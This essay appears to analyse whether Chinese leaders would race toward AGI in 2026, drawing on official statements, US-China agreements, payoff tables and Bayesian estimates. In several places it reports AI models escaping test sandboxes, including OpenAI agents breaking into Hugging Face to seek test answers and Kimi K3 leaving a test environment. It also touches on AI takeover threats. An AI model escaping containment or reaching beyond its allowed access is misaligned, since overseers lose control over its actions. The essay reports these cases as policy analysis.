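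Even American experts disagree about what the finding means. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports that some critics objected to how much data Anthropic had removed from the public version. Others pointed out that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models were improving, so more chips could explain the gain. At the other extreme, thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at less than half. Beijing would have to judge between these views from a redacted American study, and an adviser who wanted to wait could easily find arguments for waiting.

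If US companies withheld their best models, the signal would be ambiguous. A company may hold back a model because the model is dangerous, because the company lacks the chips to serve customers, or because it wants to use the model itself. Chinese analysts who can't test the model have to rely on what the company publishes, so sceptics would have little reason to change their minds. If only one company withheld its best model, it would probably look like a commercial decision. That explanation would be much less convincing if all the leading US companies stopped releasing their best models while their spending kept rising.

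So far the practice has also made Chinese developers look better than they are. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff investigated with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. A Chinese official could take this as proof that open models are better, and overlook the more capable models that only a few companies were allowed to try.

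A breakthrough at a Chinese laboratory would be the most convincing evidence, because officials could send their own experts to test it and wouldn't have to wonder whether it was American propaganda. But such a breakthrough is unlikely to come first if, as Yao Shunyu said in ChinaTalk's transcript, few Chinese researchers take big risks on unproven ideas. Z.ai is taking such a risk. In July its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on the Touch High Project, an effort to build AI that can improve itself.

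DeepSeek's R1 encouraged Beijing to deploy Chinese models widely. If a private Chinese company reached AGI, or came close, officials might see less need for a state project. They might protect the company, restrict its staff and exports, and give it as many chips as it wanted, without declaring AGI a national goal.

A single event would probably not convince Chinese leaders that AGI was close. The most persuasive evidence might be private intelligence that American laboratories had automated most of their research, along with a Chinese team's reproduction of part of the result. The intelligence would make the matter urgent, and the reproduction would counter the suspicion that Americans were bluffing.

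### Beijing's reactions in 2026

Several of these triggers partly occurred in 2026, beginning with a cyber capability. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match its ability to find security flaws, the Wall Street Journal reported. In August Z.ai said it had done so, but the claim needs independent testing because Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, had lagged well behind in hacking tests only a month earlier. Beijing's push is the closest thing to racing in the year's public record, but officials wanted only one ability and left the work to companies.

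The alarm persisted into September, when AFP reported, in a story carried by Gulf News, that the hacking ability of the top models was leading Beijing to see AI's dangers in a new light. A small team in California had just said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program, or worm, that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most important app.

The summer's agent incidents raised a different fear, that AI might act without anyone ordering it to. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for information about the test. In a commentary on Qiushi's website on 24 July, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote that what people had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong compared the models to a pupil who climbs out of an exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers, and explained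 that an AI can do great harm without malice if it pursues a single goal with enough tools. Zhong cited both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of complete loss of control and Yann LeCun's reply that such fears project human behaviour onto machines, and sided with those who consider the risk real.

Zhong still concluded that countries must on no account refuse to develop AI, and should govern it faster as they develop it. The commentary blamed the incident on loose American regulation. That explanation became harder to defend in August, when Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the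 safety of AI agents.

In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi himself asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think, and how to guarantee safety once algorithms take part in decisions. He said AI should always remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He also called on countries to oppose invoking national security too broadly in AI, a veiled criticism of American chip controls. Nothing reported from the speech suggests that he expected thinking machines soon, or that he wanted China to build them first.

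A more revealing account of the conference comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a new-media brand of the state broadcaster CCTV, in an article HK01 reprinted as *2026世界人工智能大會｜中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026). It said the industry was accelerating towards tongyong rengong zhineng (which could mean AGI or only general-purpose AI), then asked whether pushing the technology to its limits would bring growth to all countries. The writer had expected exhibitors to be talking mostly about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released just before the conference, but found them absorbed in their own applications. If the writer meant AGI, this is a small example of someone close to the state who thinks it is coming and doesn't consider it the main point.

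Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, and state media attacked it at once. The Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", days after relaying the Anthropic researchers' warnings without much hostility. China Daily called the agreement between Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" and compared their proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes both newspapers, as well as a foreign ministry spokesman who complained of fearmongering. They objected mainly to Americans writing the rules without China, and none of them seems to have argued that the models were weaker than Amodei claimed.

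Chen Yixin's article appeared in a magazine of the internet regulator on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV Profit, saw no sign that the timing was coordinated. It called the article one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses AI's dangers. Chen did not mention the American proposals. He worried most that hostile forces would use fake images, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide society. He also worried that foreign intelligence agencies would collect Chinese data more easily, and that models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger critical infrastructure.

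Chen called AI the core engine of a new technological revolution, but in the published accounts the danger comes mostly from people who use it against China. Catherine Thorbecke makes the same contrast in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), writing that Beijing's more immediate nightmare is AI helping humans tear society apart. Chen also accused countries with an advantage in AI of using security as an excuse to control technology and build closed systems. So Chen, the minister best placed to know what American laboratories are hiding, interpreted their secrecy, at least in public, as an attempt at monopoly.

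In mid-November, days before Xi met President Trump, Qiushi published an article with a stronger warning. jacquesthibs reports that it described an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term is looser than the English one, and some Chinese readers took it to mean only a burst of progress. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

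Recursive self-improvement might produce an intelligence explosion, so the phrase is closer to American thinking about AGI than anything in the Five-Year Plan. It also fits the idea better than Yu's talk of "self-evolution" in the same journal in May, which referred to faster product releases. But as jacquesthibs reports it, Qiushi's warning is about what such an explosion could do, and the reported details don't include a date for one.

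### What changed and what did not

Official attention to loss of control has clearly grown. The internet regulator discussed it before 2026, but mostly as something for the future.

| Date | Official text or speech | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power |
| September 2025 | Second version | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control |
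| May 2026 | Joint rules on AI agents | "Operational loss of control" becomes a present risk that developers must be able to stop |
| July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai speech | AI should always remain under human control |
| September 2026 | Third version of the framework | AI is increasingly able to act for people, affect the physical world and deceive |
| November 2026 | Qiushi article | An intelligence explosion could threaten human survival |

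The trend began well before Mythos and the agent incidents, so they can't explain all of it. People's Daily published Zeng's dialogue on superintelligence in January. Still, the move from distant possibilities to rules for today's products is a real change, and so is Xi's mention of the subject in a speech. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy with an office in Beijing, told AFP that jumps in capability, "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all made AI a higher priority. He also said Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, which it can manage through regulation, and not as "a 'god-in-a-box'".

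Priorities have not visibly changed. On 26 November, about ten days after the Qiushi warning, People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026) celebrated smart cars, robotic arms and driverless mining trucks. A week earlier, Ai and Zhu (2026) mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a Guangming Daily essay that was otherwise about sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* ridiculed a New York Times opinion piece's prediction that China would soon panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, and cited AI+ as evidence of well-considered policy.

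Money and organisation, two of the three levels at which a pivot could appear, also seem unchanged. By early December 2026 Beijing had announced no national AGI project, no pooling of the laboratories' chips and no central budget for building AGI. Language, the third level, has moved towards caution.

Chinese AI companies take AGI more seriously than the government does. Jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If officials base their expectations on what the companies believe, they may expect AI that can do most human work, but not AI that would give its first owner a lasting advantage. They could then believe that AGI was close without seeing it as an emergency.

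### Why 2026 is a weak test

By December, China's leaders had had only about eight months to respond to Mythos and less than five to the Hugging Face break-in. They have usually taken about half a year to make a first statement after a shock, and sometimes much longer. Qiushi can print Xi's speeches months after he gives them, so anything he told the Politburo about AGI in November might not appear until spring 2027.

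Preparations may also be secret. AI applications could provide cover, as peaceful atomic energy did for the bomb programme in 1955. Disagreement within China is hard to see from outside, too. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology investment firm, told AFP that Chinese and American worries about AI safety are more alike than different, but that people in China don't debate them in public.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests that the silence is only weak evidence that Chinese leaders are unconvinced. Suppose an observer thought at the start of the year that there was a 20 percent chance the leadership would become convinced AGI was close. Suppose too that convinced leaders would give some public sign by December half the time, and that unconvinced ones never would. Seeing no sign should then lower the observer's estimate to 11 percent. If convinced leaders would give a sign only one time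 in five, the estimate should fall only to about 17 percent.

The public warnings are weak evidence that Chinese leaders think AGI is close or have decided to build it. An official who fears an intelligence explosion may think it is 20 years away, or may think it is near and want to prevent it. Xi's demand for human control is consistent with either restraining China's laboratories or funding them while keeping them obedient.

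The year was also a much better test of some triggers than of others. Mythos had striking cyber capabilities and Anthropic withheld it, but there was no American national project. METR's study, the strongest public evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, came out in November, so officials in Beijing had had at most a few weeks to consider it by early December.

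## If they were convinced, would they race?

Even if Chinese leaders came to believe that AGI was close, they might disagree about what to do. One Politburo member might conclude that China must build it first, and another that nobody should build it yet. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as basing most of one's decisions about advanced AI on the goal of reaching AGI before others. By that definition, a country can want AGI and build very good models without racing.

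Beijing would have at least five possible responses.

| Response | What it would involve | When it would appeal most |
|---|---|---|
| All-out push | Pooling chips and researchers to reach AGI first, or very soon after the United States | AGI promises lasting power, and China has enough chips to affect the outcome |
| Faster following | Copying American advances sooner and preparing to scale up | Leads still disappear within months |
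| Negotiation | Agreeing on limits or safeguards with Washington | Both governments fear losing control of AI, and each can check on the other |
| Deterrence or disruption | Threatening to interfere with an American bid for sole control, or actually interfering | An American lead looks decisive and China can't match it |
| Restraint at home | Limiting what Chinese laboratories may build | Advanced AI seems to endanger Party rule whoever builds it |

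### The fear of lasting American dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind most calls to race: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and another country is already racing or probably will. Americans usually make this argument about the United States, but a Chinese official could adopt it almost unchanged.

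Americans have also given that official plenty of evidence for the last assumption. The US government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

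The security argument is even stronger for the Chinese Communist Party than for Washington. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that a democracy with a decisive advantage might leave other countries mostly alone, or might spread and entrench liberal democracy. Many Americans would find both possibilities reassuring, but the second would end the Party's rule. Its leaders would have reason to spend heavily on preventing that even if they thought it unlikely, as long as they expected the spending to work.

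The assumption about decisive advantage is the easiest to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a country could take to protect its nuclear weapons. If he is right, China could lose the race and still deter an attack. But nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the Party from a much richer rival or from AI-driven subversion at home. Its leaders would also have to be very sure of Fearon's argument before staking their survival on it.

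### Would the Party's fear of losing control hold it back?

The Party also has political reasons not to build AGI. A company that owned AGI could become a rival centre of power, and so could an AGI that nobody controlled. In the summer of 2026 Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. During his September visit to Washington he said that China and the United States should both develop AI well and control it well. Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制 官媒：面对AI挑战须并肩作战* reports that the state broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian drew attention to the part about control and connected it with misuse and loss of control.

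Employment is another concern. When urban youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, China's statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months. AGI could take over much of the office work that graduates hope to do. But AI+ threatens some of the same jobs, and Beijing is pressing ahead with it. Leaders could also build AGI and then restrict its use, so fear of unemployment is a better reason to deploy AGI slowly than to avoid building it.

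Past decisions show that the Party will accept large economic losses to control private companies, though it makes exceptions. In November 2020, regulators stopped what would have been the largest share listing in history, by the financial technology company Ant Group. In 2021, the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which wiped out most of a large industry. However, neither decision risked giving a foreign rival a decisive advantage.

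China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a closer test, because regulators wrote them when Chinese companies were trying to catch up with ChatGPT. The April draft required companies to ensure that their chatbots' output was true and accurate. By July, regulators had softened this requirement and exempted systems not offered to the Chinese public, which left laboratories free to experiment while regulators kept control over what people could read.

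If leaders treated AGI in the same way, their concern with control would affect how China built it more than whether it did. They might choose one or two trusted laboratories, station officials there and keep the models away from the public. Restraint at home would protect the Party from a Chinese AGI but not from an American one, so while American laboratories kept going, the fear of falling behind would probably outweigh the concern with control. Leaders might hold back if they decided that nobody could control AGI, since a Chinese project would then add to the danger, but they would want to stop the Americans too.

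### Racing because the other side might

In a security dilemma, the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the second country responds in kind. Two governments can end up in an AI race this way even if both would prefer to avoid one. The table below uses invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better and China's payoff comes first.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
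|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **China races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But if China expects the United States to race, it should race too, because it then gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for the United States. Each may therefore race only because it expects the other to.

Let p be the probability China assigns to the United States racing. Holding back is worth 4(1 − p) to China, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p, so racing is better when p is greater than one third. Fear of lasting dominance lowers that threshold sharply. If holding back while the United States races were worth −10 to China instead of 0, racing would be better whenever p exceeded one in thirteen, or about 8 percent.

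Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that supporters of racing assume different payoffs, with racing alone worth 4 and joint restraint only 3. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that ranking because a race is dangerous even for the likely winner. They list five possible catastrophes, including a takeover by AI with the wrong goals and a preventive war by a country afraid of losing. They define a catastrophe as something at least as bad as 100 million deaths. The five depend on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to answer the others.

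They concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. But they consider such certainty implausible, and they point out that each country can influence what the other does. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

This is good advice for Americans, but it is less helpful to a Chinese leader who thinks the United States has already started. For him only the right-hand column matters, and he has to judge whether China's payoff from racing is 2. China has much less compute, so it could race, add to the risk of an accident and still finish far behind. It might do better to follow faster, negotiate or threaten to interfere.

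The strongest reply to both papers is that restraint is hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The same chips can serve hospitals by day and train a new model at night. A laboratory could automate its research without releasing anything, and satellites could not detect better algorithms. A government that kept its promise might therefore learn too late that the other had not.

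Inspections would help by giving the honest side time to respond. If they raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, China should race only if p exceeded two thirds, up from one third. The United States and China would first have to agree on a limit, and a limit on the largest data centres would probably be easier to check than one on research.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

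Xi and Trump met three times in 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, matters here mainly as preparation for the later ones. In November Xi said that he and Trump had used the months "from Beijing to Washington" to define a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Lianhe Zaobao reports that in late September China's foreign ministry had already described talks on AI as a natural part of building that relationship.

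From 20 to 23 September, Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks in New York and Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The two officials also created an AI dialogue under the trade talks and held its first session, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

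After Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They planned another round of the dialogue for November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

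Trump soon said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and would not open its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed a lead of at least a year, longer than most measurements suggest. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

Beijing had wanted a broader arrangement, and it accepted the narrow bilateral deal without giving up that proposal. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set international rules, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. When a reporter asked in September whether the new arrangement was closer to American thinking, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, but said that China was willing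 to talk to Washington too.

The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xinhua, the State Council's news agency, reported that Xi then urged him to work with China on guarding against AI's safety risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump spoke of more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two men agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

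American officials described a bigger achievement the next day. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". But nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would begin or how the two countries would apply them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

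| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording but still says "artificial intelligence" |
| Human control | Leaders agreed on human involvement in military decisions | Xi said AI in general should stay under human control; Xinhua did not mention military AI |
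| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said he and Xi agreed to develop some | Not in Xinhua's report of the meeting |

The dialogue and the incident channel are the firmest results, because both governments announced them in nearly the same words. The military understanding is plausible, because Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Bessent described a wider version of the same idea. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The guardrails are so far only an intention that Trump announced.

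None of these agreements limits training runs, chips or research into AGI. The incident channel could stop a runaway AI agent from starting a crisis, but both countries could use it without slowing their work on AGI.

A real limit would be much harder to negotiate. If both countries paused large training runs while China kept building chip factories, China would use the pause to catch up, so Washington would want limits on chips as well. Beijing would see chip limits as a way to make the American lead permanent. It would also have to trust the agreement to outlast Trump. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of Hutong Research says Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

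### Threatening to stop the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argues that a bid for sole control of superintelligence would invite sabotage. The winner could dominate its rivals if the bid succeeded, and those rivals might all die if the AI escaped control. They would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it finished.

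Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading powers, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to disrupt. A government that understood this would not make the bid.

Threatening to interfere with an American AGI project would appeal to Chinese leaders who thought that the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage and that they couldn't match it, because interfering with a project costs far less than building an equal one. But the United States could make the same threat against a Chinese project, so Beijing would also have a reason not to launch an open crash programme.

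One objection is that China would have to know when to act. A laboratory that has automated most of its research may look much the same from outside as one that has not. China might be too late if it waited for proof, but acting sooner would risk attacking the United States over a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a country threatens to retaliate only after it has been attacked, which it can hardly fail to notice.

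Sabotage might also cause only a delay. Developers can keep copies of their models elsewhere, repair the damage and protect the next site better. They would then have more reason to keep their work secret, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

The most serious objection is that interference could lead to war between two nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophes they consider, though they think carefully designed deterrence might still be better than racing. Supporters of threatening interference can reply that it doesn't have to be certain to succeed, since even a modest chance of losing a project that cost hundreds of billions of dollars might make a government hesitate. That is a reasonable argument for making the threat, but it gives much less reason to carry it out.

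### Which responses fit together

Faster following would complement almost every other response. Better models would give China more influence in negotiations and some protection if talks failed. Restraint at home would also support negotiation, because Washington has little reason to accept limits on American laboratories if Chinese ones have none.

China could negotiate while making an all-out push only if the push stayed secret. Beijing might keep talking to gain time and chips. On 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, so an open push could quickly end China's remaining American supply. But China seems to have little interest in that supply at the moment. Bessent said the same day that it was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s.

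Sabotage would probably end the talks, but an unspoken threat of it might give Washington a reason to take the negotiations seriously. The threat would also be more credible if China weren't seeking sole control itself, since it could then present itself as defending a limit that it also observed.

If Chinese leaders were convinced that AGI was close but still lacked chips, they would therefore have good reason both to follow the Americans faster and to negotiate. They would be much more likely to race if they had enough compute to change the outcome, or expected to have it before the Americans finished. In either case they could accept strict controls on how Chinese companies used AGI, because those controls would do little to slow its development.

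## What signs would show that a pivot had begun?

If Beijing announced a national AGI project, the pivot would be obvious. A quiet pivot would be harder to spot, and the best evidence would be sacrifices China had made for it, such as diverting chips from serving paying customers. By early December 2026, outsiders had seen several things that a pivot might produce, but most of them have ordinary explanations.

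The delays in this table are rough guesses at how long after a decision outsiders would notice each sign.

| Group | What outsiders would see | Where | Delay | Innocent explanation | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The Politburo sets a target or date for AGI | Official meeting summaries | About six months, or never if the pivot is secret | The Chinese term can mean general-purpose AI | Not seen |
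| Language | Provinces and companies adopt AGI slogans | Local plans, press releases | Weeks | They want subsidies | Common since 2023 |
| Institutions | A central body gains power over laboratories' chips and staff | Appointments, company filings | One to six months | Supervision of safety or exports | Not seen |
| Institutions | Rival laboratories merge on government orders | Company registrations, staff moves | Three months to a year | Weak companies are failing | Not seen |
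| Budgets | Beijing funds one laboratory and cuts other AI programmes | Budget reports, company accounts | Up to a year | Ordinary industrial policy | Not seen |
| Budgets | Technology companies invest much more | Quarterly results | Three to six months | Customers want more AI services | Seen at Alibaba |
| Compute and power | Commercial services lose chips to one laboratory | Prices, usage limits, outages | Weeks | Everyone is short of chips | Shortage, but no known reassignment |
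| Compute and power | Beijing drops its limits on foreign chips | Import rules, Nvidia's sales | Weeks to months | Chinese chips aren't good enough yet | Partly seen in July |
| Compute and power | One laboratory gets a site using hundreds of megawatts | Satellite images, tenders | Months after building starts | Demand for chatbots and agents | DeepSeek plans a large site, but to run its models |
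| People and secrecy | Leading researchers stop publishing | Papers, conferences | Six months to a year | Companies guard trade secrets | No general silence known |
| People and secrecy | Laboratories keep their best models even from Chinese customers | Product releases | Three to six months | Safety worries, or delayed training | Not seen; some withhold weights but still sell access |
| People and secrecy | Top researchers need permission to travel | Press reports | Weeks | Fear of losing them to rivals | Seen since early 2026 |

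### Signs that cost something

The strong signs of a pivot would be measures that hurt companies or people, such as taking chips from ByteDance's customers, forcing DeepSeek and Alibaba to share their methods, or telling famous scientists to stop publishing. Beijing would be unlikely to do any of these unless the goal mattered a great deal to it. New provincial AGI programmes and chief executives' praise for AGI are weak signs, because both happen whether or not Beijing has changed its mind. A province can start a programme without diverting anything from AI+, and a chief executive gives up nothing by praising AGI.

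Official language can sound like mobilisation without being about AGI. On 26 November Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to China's intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that security competition was shifting from equipment to algorithms. He wanted stronger central Party leadership over national security, and told officials to prepare for the worst. But according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), he wanted to build a national network that would use AI to detect technological, financial and biological threats. That network would need a lot of data from many ministries, but it would not need AGI.

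VOA notes that the October guidelines contain 19 measures but leave agencies to work out standards and responsibilities, so they did not create the kind of body a pivot would need. Business Standard's *China vows to curb tech investment bubbles, keep AI risks under check* (2026) reports that the guidelines also told officials to avoid "swarm-like" rushes into high technology. If Beijing later exempted AGI from the penalties for blind investment, that would be much better evidence of a pivot than another mention of the new whole-nation system.

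One of the strong signs partly appeared in July, when Beijing began to relax its limits on buying Nvidia's H200. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reports that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. Analysts thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training frontier models while Chinese chipmakers caught up. This deserves some weight, because an AGI project would train frontier models. Still, a government in a hurry would probably have dropped the limits altogether or sent most of the chips to one laboratory. In September Beijing considered allowing another Nvidia chip, designed for professional computers, for the plainly commercial reason that companies lacked the compute to run their chatbots and agents, according to Liu, in *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New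 Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

This sign may not be available again for a while. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*), so even if Beijing now lifted every limit on purchases, outsiders would see no increase.

### How American controls have blurred the signs

The US rules of November 2026, which restrict Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad, have made several other signs less informative. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that all three companies are moving part of their 2027 budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting them. A surge in orders for Huawei chips, which would have been worth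 investigating a year ago, will therefore be expected in 2027.

The same rules give laboratories an innocent reason to release nothing for long periods. Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot has warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. A year without a release could therefore mean that a laboratory was working on a secret state project or only that it was waiting for chips.

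Company spending is also an ambiguous sign. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60 percent in the quarter to September, to 50.5 billion yuan, while revenue from its AI cloud and compute services rose 53 percent. A business growing that fast would invest more even without a pivot. The amount is also modest for an AGI race. At that quarterly rate, Alibaba would spend about $30 billion a year, compared with the $650 billion that Chan says the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2026.

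Secrecy has increased, but mostly in ways that still let China sell access to its models abroad. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that Beijing had held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. In October, Beijing published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of the most advanced models. Foreigners could still pay to use those models through websites and cloud services. The draft also exempts research already in the public domain and promises easier licences for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

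CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that one criterion in the draft controls is training compute of at least 10²⁶ operations, about four times Cunningham's estimate for Kimi K3. If a Chinese company applied for a licence on that ground, the application could be useful to outsiders because it would confirm a much larger training run than any now known in China.

Alibaba has released its latest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot have weakened their models' ability to attack computer systems. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* links these steps to the draft rules and to fears of misuse. A company that still sells access to its best model isn't hiding what the model can do. Withholding the model from Chinese customers too would be more suspicious, because the company would lose revenue at home for no obvious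 commercial reason.

Some recent evidence points away from a pivot. On 24 October the State Council told provinces how to keep AI+ "employment-friendly", asking for a "steady and cautious" approach in labour-intensive industries and risk assessments of projects likely to destroy many jobs. Colville also reports, in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, that the internet regulator helped host a conference in early November mainly about open-source AI, and that engineers are finding it harder to get jobs at Chinese AI laboratories. The laboratories have mostly finished building their teams and now want people with specific skills. In a pivot they would probably be hiring as many good engineers as they could find. Officials still measure success by adoption. At a recent briefing, the industry ministry said that more than 30 percent of large industrial firms were using AI, according to Pogled.info, a Bulgarian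 site.

AI+ could slow down next year because of the October instructions on jobs. An observer who saw only the slowdown might think that Beijing was moving resources to AGI.

### How much should one sign change an estimate?

The strength of a sign depends on how much more likely it is if a pivot has begun than if it has not. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign with a pivot ÷ chance of the sign without one)

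Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a pivot has begun, or odds of 1 to 9. The observer then learns that several companies have lost chips to one laboratory. If that would happen 60 percent of the time in a pivot and 10 percent of the time otherwise, it is six times more likely in a pivot. The odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. A new provincial AGI programme would be weaker evidence. If it had a 90 percent chance of appearing in a pivot and a 60 percent chance otherwise, it would be only 1.5 times more likely in a pivot, and the probability would rise from 10 percent to about 14 percent.

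| Evidence | Odds of a pivot | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One weak sign (1.5 times likelier) | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| One strong sign (6 times likelier) | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Two strong signs with unrelated causes | 36 to 9 | 80% |
| Two strong signs, mostly with the same cause | 7.2 to 9 | 44% |

The last two rows differ in how much the second sign adds once the observer has seen the first. Suppose companies lose chips to one laboratory and that laboratory's researchers then stop publishing. If a secret military project short of AGI would usually cause both, the second sign might follow the first 75 percent of the time without a pivot and 90 percent with one. The second sign is then only 1.2 times as likely in a pivot, so it raises the probability from 40 to 44 percent. Multiplying the odds by six again would give 80 percent, which is far too high.

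Weak signs are even easier to overcount. If five provinces start AGI programmes and an observer multiplies by 1.5 each time, the probability reaches 46 percent, higher than after one strong sign. But the provinces may be copying one another, in which case the fifth programme adds almost no new evidence.

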